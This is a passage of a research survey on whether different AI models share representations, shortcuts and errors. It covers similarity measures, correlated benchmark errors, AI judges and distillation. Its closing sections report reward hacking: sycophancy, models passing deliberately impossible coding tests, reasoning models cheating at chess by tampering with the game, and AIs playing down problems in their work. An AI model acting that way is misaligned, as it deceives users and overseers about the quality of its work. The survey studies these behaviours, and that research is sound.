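Chance agreement falls even faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006. The observed overlap was therefore about twice chance on the small set and fourteen times chance on the large one. The two models still disagreed about more than 99% of the nearest neighbours in the large set, so their agreement was slight, though above chance. By contrast, the overlap between language models that differed only in their seed barely changed with the number of images.

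### Can calibration hide convergence?

The most important objection from Shi and colleagues concerns the calibration itself. They calculate the average CKA after random shuffling as

√(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two representations vary. This chance level differs between layers, and the layer with the highest chance level need not be the one with the highest real score. When researchers calibrate the maximum over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the highest chance level.

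Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has a maximum of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.45. The larger model's raw score is higher, but its calibrated score is only 0.18, compared with 0.29 for the small one. Calibrated scores can therefore fall with model size even as raw scores rise, if the threshold rises faster than the raw score.

In four families of language models, Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models. A correlation of 1 means CKA always rises with size.

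| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the layers in advance, halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the families. The weakened trend that Gröger and colleagues found could therefore come from calibrating a maximum, and global convergence remains an open question.

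This does not establish that global convergence occurs. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the models changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. Clipping can therefore determine whether even agreement on neighbourhoods (mKNN), which every side accepts, grows or shrinks with model size.

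### Comparing individual features

A similarity score for a whole layer cannot show which features two models share. Researchers often look for individual features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction corresponds to one feature people can understand, such as adverbs of frequency.

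Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if their directions were similar enough. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder. The figure was 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder. Both Pythia autoencoders had a feature for words like "often" and "sometimes", but only one had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

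Each of these comparisons used only one language model, so all the disagreement came from the tool, and the numbers do not measure how much two models differ. If two dictionaries for the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between the dictionaries of two different models would be no evidence that the models differ.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated why the dictionaries disagree. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share but did not eliminate it.

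Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. As a group, however, they covered much the same subspace in every run. Different runs may learn different axes for the same subspace. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which twenty features lay in a two-dimensional subspace. Autoencoders recovered the subspace, but the directions they learned within it varied with the seed.

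Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. An autoencoder with a softer limit on the number of active features had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced GPT-2's activations less accurately. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but an automated labelling method still found plausible descriptions for the features. Stability across seeds is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a plausible description is.

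Another way to avoid mismatched dictionaries is to train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same list of features. The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries.

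This is good evidence that one set of features can describe four models from different developers. But the training rewarded the dictionary for using the same features in every model, so the result cannot show how similar the features would be without that reward. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary is possible for the models they tested. The dictionary also describes only what the models encode.

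Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran the same 22,248 pictures of objects through 162 vision models. They calculated how similarly each model represented every pair of pictures and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model, without using sparse autoencoders. They then scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models, with results from about 0 to 0.54. To separate disagreement between models from disagreement caused by the method, these scores can be compared with those from repeating the analysis on the same model, which had a median of 0.84. Even the most universal dimensions therefore recurred less consistently across models than dimensions typically did across repeated analyses of one model.

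People usually found a common concept, such as food or animals, in the pictures associated with the most universal dimensions, but they could not interpret 78% of the least universal ones. Neither architecture nor training data explained which models had more universal dimensions, and untrained networks scored close to the minimum for universality.

Dimensions based on visual properties, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality, so the results do not show that models share core features and differ mainly in their shortcuts. A recognisable concept can also be a shortcut, as when classifiers mistook bird feeders for hummingbirds.

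### Same representation, different rule

Even identical representations do not guarantee the same shortcut. Suppose classifier G places every invented digit exactly where A does, but its last layer uses the shape axis, while A's uses the colour axis. CKA and mKNN are both 1 for this pair, yet A gets every red eight and green three wrong and G gets them all right.

Classifiers can also give the same answers when their internal representations differ. Classifier H places the digits where C does but answers by colour. A and H give the same answers to all four digits, although their CKA is 0.47 and they share no nearest neighbours.

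Any network that ends with a linear layer can change its internal representation without changing its output. Suppose the output is Wh, where h is the representation and W is the final layer's weights. For any invertible matrix V, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WV⁻¹Vh = Wh. But V can stretch the representation enough to change the distances between inputs and which inputs are neighbours. Braun and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, similarity of representation can be completely unrelated to similarity of function.

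Models that produce the same outputs could still tend to have similar representations, since training may favour some of these equivalent representations over others. Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. All the best solutions for a given training set produce the same reconstructions. Whether their representations looked alike depended on weight decay, a routine training setting. Without it, none of 48 pairs of runs met the study's standard for agreement on CKA or neighbours, however much data they trained on. With it, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples.

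The effect was milder in networks trained to classify images. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Training procedures may therefore align representations more often than the mathematics requires. But even with this alignment, two last layers could use different features of the same representation.

Networks that use different features can also have high neighbour overlap on ordinary test images when those features usually appear together. If hummingbirds usually appear near feeders, for example, one network might place the photographs close together because of the birds and another because of the feeders. The overlap would fall if the test included photographs of each without the other.

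### Language models on problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then compared the models' representations on 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved.

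The models' representations were more similar on the hard problems (mean CKA 0.897) than on the easy ones (0.830). If models converged because they were forming a more accurate picture of the world, we would expect more similarity on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention widely over hard problems, which makes their representations more alike. If this is right, the similarity comes from how models process problems they cannot solve, not from a shared way of solving them.

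They also split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This would suggest that the models represent problems similarly but produce their answers differently. If so, a tester who found similar representations of a misleading cue in two models would know little about how each model then uses it.

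Another test better separated encoding a feature from using it. A probe trained to predict from one model's representations whether that model would succeed could predict whether another model would succeed with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But deleting the directions the probe used changed only 5.5% of answers to the easy problems. The models may share some information about whether they will be right, but they do not seem to use it much.

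One reason to treat the CKA results cautiously is that untrained models had a higher mean CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that untrained image networks could be about as similar as trained ones. A high score may therefore reflect only the shared transformer design and input text. The average overlap of nearest neighbours also fell after training, from 0.592 to 0.435, so the drop in similarity is not specific to CKA.

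Around 200 problems per group is also very few for models that represent each input with between about 1,500 and 5,000 numbers. Two unrelated representations that each vary along 100 effective dimensions would have an expected CKA of 0.50 on 201 problems, 0.45 on 224 and 0.13 on 800, according to the formula for chance-level CKA. The hard group could therefore have a higher CKA partly because it is smaller. It may also contain a different mix of subjects, which could raise CKA if all the models separate, say, mathematics from common sense.

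Neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of only about 2% here, was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), so group size probably does not explain the whole pattern. But the pattern varied by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 in truthfulness and only 0.007 in common sense, and it was lower by 0.122 in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and each subject had only about 50 hard problems on average.

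The drop in CKA after the decision point is much larger than the difference between hard and easy problems, so small measurement errors are less likely to explain it. But the same study reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers overall, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. The split between layers before and after the decision may depend heavily on where the probe first beats chance, and the probe is only slightly better than guessing.

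Even if the hard-problem result holds up, it would not show that the models share shortcuts, because similar representations did not make the models more likely to agree. In a further comparison, CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

### Detecting shortcuts planted on purpose

A fairer test of similarity scores applies them to models known to rely on different shortcuts. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) included such a test in *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They added an artificial cue for the label to the training data. The cue was always right for one group of five models, random for another, and right for a fixed share of the examples for each remaining group. The models within a group differed only in their seeds and in details of the added cues.

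They then gave all the models test inputs with random cues and checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. A score of 1 means every pair from the same group ranked above every pair from different groups. With four groups, random rankings would score about 0.21. The benchmark's main examples include a network for graph data, the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet-18. Jaccard similarity, like mKNN, measures the overlap between neighbours.

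| Similarity measure | Graph network | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Similarity scores can distinguish models that rely on a shortcut to different degrees. They did so perfectly for ResNet-18, and CKA did so for the graph network, but no measure scored above 0.64 for BERT. This is a serious weakness because BERT is the closest of the three to the language models whose shortcuts people most want to predict.

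The conditions were also favourable, because all the models in a comparison had the same architecture and differed mainly in the planted shortcut. Models from different developers differ in many other ways, any of which could raise or lower a similarity score. The benchmark tested only whether scores were higher within groups than between them, so it provides no threshold above which two models can be assumed to share a shortcut.

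When Klabunde and colleagues compared models that differed only in their seed, models with more similar representations tended to have more similar outputs. With CKA as the measure of representational similarity, the correlation was 0.58 for the graph network, 0.48 for BERT and 0.30 for ResNet-18. Someone with hundreds of training runs could use similarity scores to choose a varied sample for closer study, but the correlations are too weak for the scores to replace testing the models.

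The shortcut test also depended on inputs in which the cue no longer matched the label. A tester with such inputs can compare the models' answers on them, which shows more directly whether each model uses the cue.

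## How often language models make the same mistakes, and why

Researchers can compare the mistakes of language models directly because hundreds of models have answered the same public test questions. Multiple-choice tests are especially useful because they show whether two models that missed the same question chose the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards, one with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions and the other with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choices among the wrong options would match 13% of the time, and 60% on the second, where random choices would match 33% of the time.

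Some pairs agreed much more often. Two Llama models, one of which was probably developed from the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement, holding the others fixed. The table gives the main results in percentage points.

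| Characteristic of the pair | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 to +1.4 | +5.4 to +5.5 |
| Extra when both are more accurate by that much | +2.3 | +2.6 |

On the smaller leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different developers both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74%. Agreement on this leaderboard therefore depends more on the models' accuracy than on whether they come from different developers.

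### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o. The observed agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer from these probabilities:

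c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o).

If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options in a question, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1).

CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), the same form as error consistency.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 60 right, and both get the same 30 wrong. Their error consistency is 0.58 regardless of which wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.66 if they choose the same wrong option on all 30 questions, but 0.32 if they do so on only 10, the number expected if they picked wrong options at random.

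To see how similarity changes with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher average CAPA across subject categories in two collections of difficult questions. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions.

Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. But CAPA's chance level is calculated as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. More capable models may rule out the obviously wrong options and choose only plausible ones when they err, which would raise CAPA even if the models shared no shortcuts.

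### Newer models

Models from 2026 show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If the models had made independent errors at their average accuracy of about 0.75, their vote would have scored about 0.98. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

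If the 87% is the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option, it is less striking, because four models choosing at random among three wrong options would give the most popular one 59% of their answers on average. Random choices also produce high agreement on the measure used in *ADAGE* (2026), a test of proverbs in three languages. *ADAGE* reports convergence above 0.50 even in Amharic, where models did little better than guessing, but ten models choosing at random would give the most popular of three wrong options 49% of their answers on average.

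Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by capability rather than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave answers more like Gemini's than like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they measured agreement on all answers, right and wrong, and two accurate models often agree because both are right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. In a pool of 15 models, errors on a mixture of easier tests had a correlation of 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

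### How many independent models is a panel worth?

People often consult several models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If n models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation r, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

Independent errors would give σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth as many independent models as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

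In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula, the three forecasters are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation.

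But part of the 0.77 comes from the way Spiro measured errors. He subtracted the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, from each forecast, so all the forecasters' errors on an event include the same outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters whose guesses are unrelated to each other and to the events, and have a standard deviation of 0.2, will still have errors with a correlation of 0.86. A high correlation can therefore mean that the events were hard to predict. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

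The same question arises when several models act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Models or judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit for a very large panel |
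|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The shopping panel outperformed each of its members. But Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on its main test, about the same as its best judge (71.8%), and did worse than the best judge on two other tests.

The effective number also doesn't determine how often a whole panel will fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions. Model A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, B gets 1 and 3 wrong, and C gets 1 and 4 wrong. The error correlation between each pair is 0, but all three fail on question 1. If C had missed questions 2 and 3 instead, the pairwise correlations would still be 0, but all three would never have failed on the same question. Chen found that even a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation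 predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate.

### What a shared error can mean

A shared shortcut is one possible reason for these results. Another is that any model with incomplete knowledge would tend to choose a particular wrong option. The models could also be biased toward the same answer letter, or the answer key could be wrong.

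Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal a model's bias toward certain letters. Ding (2026) tried this on 48 graduate-level science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. GPT-4.1 kept the same answer across different orders on only 56% of them, and a smaller version did so on 35%. Both tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. A model whose answer changes with the order may not have a stable misconception about the subject.

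Ding compared GPT-4.1's errors with those of three Claude models, accounting for each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). When Ding shuffled the answers among the questions, keeping how often each model chose each letter, they matched only 38% of the time. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 also matched GPT-4.1 more often than the shuffled answers did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Letter preferences therefore don't explain all the agreement, though the samples are tiny.

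Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the answer letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little of the pattern remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation. Clusters of errors therefore may not reflect shared gaps in knowledge, although Ali did not test whether models choose the same wrong option.

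Asking questions without answer options is a stronger test, because no listed wrong answer can mislead the models. When Chen did this with graduate-level science questions, every model in the pool failed on the same 12.7% of them. So models can fail on the same questions even without a misleading option, though they may have given different wrong answers.

Faulty questions and grading also create shared errors. All four models in Ding's comparison answered D to one question whose official answer was B. Among the ten hardest legal questions, Manrique and colleagues found two that required a document the models had not received, one about a ruling too recent for their training data, and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Chen discovered that the original grading program misread long responses and regraded every answer, which changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

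Kohli tested whether difficult items explained the judges' shared errors. The panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than independent judges with the same error rates would have achieved. Grouping items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7% of this shortfall with three groups and 14% with ten. However, this grouping would miss any items that are difficult for models but easy for people.

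A few of the shared errors look like shortcuts. On items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the mistaken answers were "contradiction", although this was the right answer to only 16.5% of all items. In the legal test, models tended to choose a specific, plausible option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". A model that learned to ignore those two options could do well on most tests but fail on these questions.

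To test for that rule, researchers could write each question in two versions, one that includes the correct answer and one that replaces it with a wrong answer, so that "none of the above" becomes correct. If two models answer the first version correctly but still choose a specific option in the second, across many subjects, a shared rule is a more likely explanation than many separate misconceptions. Ordinary leaderboards don't include such pairs, so high agreement on their questions cannot establish which rule the models use.

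### Shared text, base models and teachers

Two models that use the same shortcut may not have learned it independently. A shared cause, such as overlapping training text, can lead both to learn the same rule or falsehood.

Spiro found a hint that models inherit biases from human writing. People's forecasts from before the release of ChatGPT tended to be most biased on the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison covers only five subject categories, and the correlation was not quite statistically significant.

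Experiments that control the training text provide better evidence about its influence. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and varied the structure of the errors while keeping their frequency and format fixed. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59% of the time, while much smaller models did no better than chance. The paper suggests that this preference may fail when the errors are consistent with one another. If so, many models trained on the same text could learn a common misconception that follows a regular pattern.

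Models can also share a base model, a pretrained model that developers adapt for different products. Two of the 15 models in the Colombian test, one from Meta and one from NVIDIA, have "Llama 3.3" in their names. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have built products on open Chinese models.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a third common cause. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberInsider, the agencies described millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (Reuters, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers,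 patents and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, so the problem for researchers extends beyond the six accused companies.

These links make the studies of shared errors harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers, partly to avoid the effects of distillation, but this would not rule out distillation between companies. Kim and colleagues' regression also doesn't measure which models learned from another company's outputs. Neither the US accusations nor the Reuters report shows how many shared errors distillation has caused.

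### Traits hidden in training data

A student model can learn a teacher's mistakes by imitating its wrong answers. Cloud and colleagues found a less obvious way in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although there was no mention of cats in the sequences.

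Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both began with the same weights. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of a shared history matter. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how likely each student was to name that animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from teachers without the preference.

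| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin therefore made transfer much stronger but was not necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for any student model that exceeded all the controls, so they were more likely to detect a weak or occasional effect.

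Neither experiment tested shortcuts, and a fondness for an animal may spread more easily than a rule for answering questions. Still, the results show that a student model can acquire a trait even when every visible mention of it has been removed from the teacher's outputs. They also suggest that researchers could separate the possible causes of a shared shortcut by taking models with known training histories, varying the base model, the training text and the teacher one at a time, and seeing which change makes the shortcut disappear. Comparing finished commercial models cannot isolate the cause because they differ in all three at once.

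### When one model judges another

Shared errors matter in practice because developers often use one language model to evaluate another. If a judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, the amount by which it overstates a model's accuracy is

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%. Both are wrong on 15%, and only the judge is wrong on another 5%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of their joint errors, the judge marks the model's wrong answers as correct on 9% of all questions and its correct answers as wrong on 5%. The model therefore scores 64%, four points too high. If their wrong answers matched on only a third of their joint errors, the two effects would cancel out.

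Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind on the leaderboards. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the judge's own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Removing a developer's own models from the panel would not solve the problem, because models from different developers also share errors.

Goel and colleagues had language models judge whether written answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The judge's scores were thus 30 points higher for the smaller Qwen model and 16 points higher for Llama, though some of each increase may come from the change in question format rather than the judge's errors.

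Nine judge models scored 39 models and tended to give higher scores to those whose errors were more like their own. The correlation between these scores and CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are, averaged 0.84. Much of this reflected the models' accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. Student models also gained less from training on a teacher model's labels when the two made similar mistakes.

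Choosing judges from different model families may help only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making judges more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than making them more diverse.

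Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly with probes trained to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a cross-family pair accepted a false claim almost as often as both models in a same-family pair (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, this happened slightly more often in cross-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

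Agreement between two models can therefore give false confidence. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. Gorbett and colleagues could detect some of these errors without an answer key by pairing opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check can't detect the error.

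## Shortcut-like misgeneralization that recurs across frontier models

Leaderboard questions have a fixed right answer, but much of a frontier model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which relies only on a score. Developers sample responses from the model, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A shortcut in RL is any behaviour that earns a high score more easily than doing the intended task.

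In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Some developers use an AI judge instead of people. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the model's code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these methods compress a complicated goal into one number, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same final answer, can get the same score. Training raises the score, but it can sometimes do this without improving the true quality of the responses.

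Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for every 100 words. A model that gets 60% of questions right and writes 200 words each time averages 1.0. It could raise its average to 1.4 by getting every question right or, far more easily, by writing 400 words each time.

The simplest shortcut here is a surface cue such as length. A model can also learn a hack that works in one environment, such as a way to pass a particular kind of test without solving the problem. More generally, it can learn to work out what the scoring process rewards in any environment and do that.

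### Length, flattery and position

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models and AI judges rely on five surface cues: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It used pairs of responses in which one version exaggerated a single cue. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their preferences differed from people's about 40% of the time. On average, the cues had a correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model. A developer who trains on that reward model's scores will therefore reward these cues more than people would.

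In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They also found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, so developers who hire different raters can still end up rewarding the same behaviour. Sycophancy is therefore a good candidate for a failure that recurs across companies, but this shared preference means that their models did not arrive at it independently.

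*SycEval* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions. After each model answered, the researchers objected and recorded whether it changed its answer to agree with them. The models did so in 58% of cases overall. Gemini had the highest rate at 62% and ChatGPT the lowest at 57%, a narrow range for models from three developers.

Much of this agreement did no harm, since the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%. The similar averages also don't show that the three models changed their answers on the same questions, which only a measure like error consistency could show.

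AI judges can also favour a response because of its position. *Judging the Judges* (2024) measured this bias in judges from several developers by swapping the order of the two responses. Its strength varied considerably between judges and tasks, and it mattered most when the responses were close in quality. People's ratings are an obvious source of flattery, but a preference for the first of two responses has no equally obvious source. That may be why position bias is less uniform than flattery, though differences in how developers train their judges could also explain it.

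### Cheating on flawed tests

Reward hacking is easier to measure in programming tasks because researchers can make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means that the model prioritized the tests over the instructions. The altered tasks are therefore a diagnostic set for the rule "pass the tests".

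GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version of the benchmark. More capable models generally cheated more often than weaker ones, and the rates also depended on the prompt's wording and how much access the model had to the tests. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing these conditions.

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) reports a similar divide between kinds of model. The researchers asked language models to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often cheated without any prompting to do so, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. In this test, o3 behaved more like R1 than like GPT-4o, which is also from OpenAI. RL on tasks with checkable answers is a plausible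 cause, since both o3 and R1 had a great deal of it, but reasoning models are also better at finding ways to cheat. Distillation between companies could also contribute.

Newer models still behave this way. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as training on the test set or playing down problems in their work. However, the rate differs between models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

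These results justify testing any new coding model for reward hacking. They are much less useful for predicting which hack it will use, because the available hacks depend on the task and training can only reinforce a hack that the model has already found.

### A general tendency to seek reward

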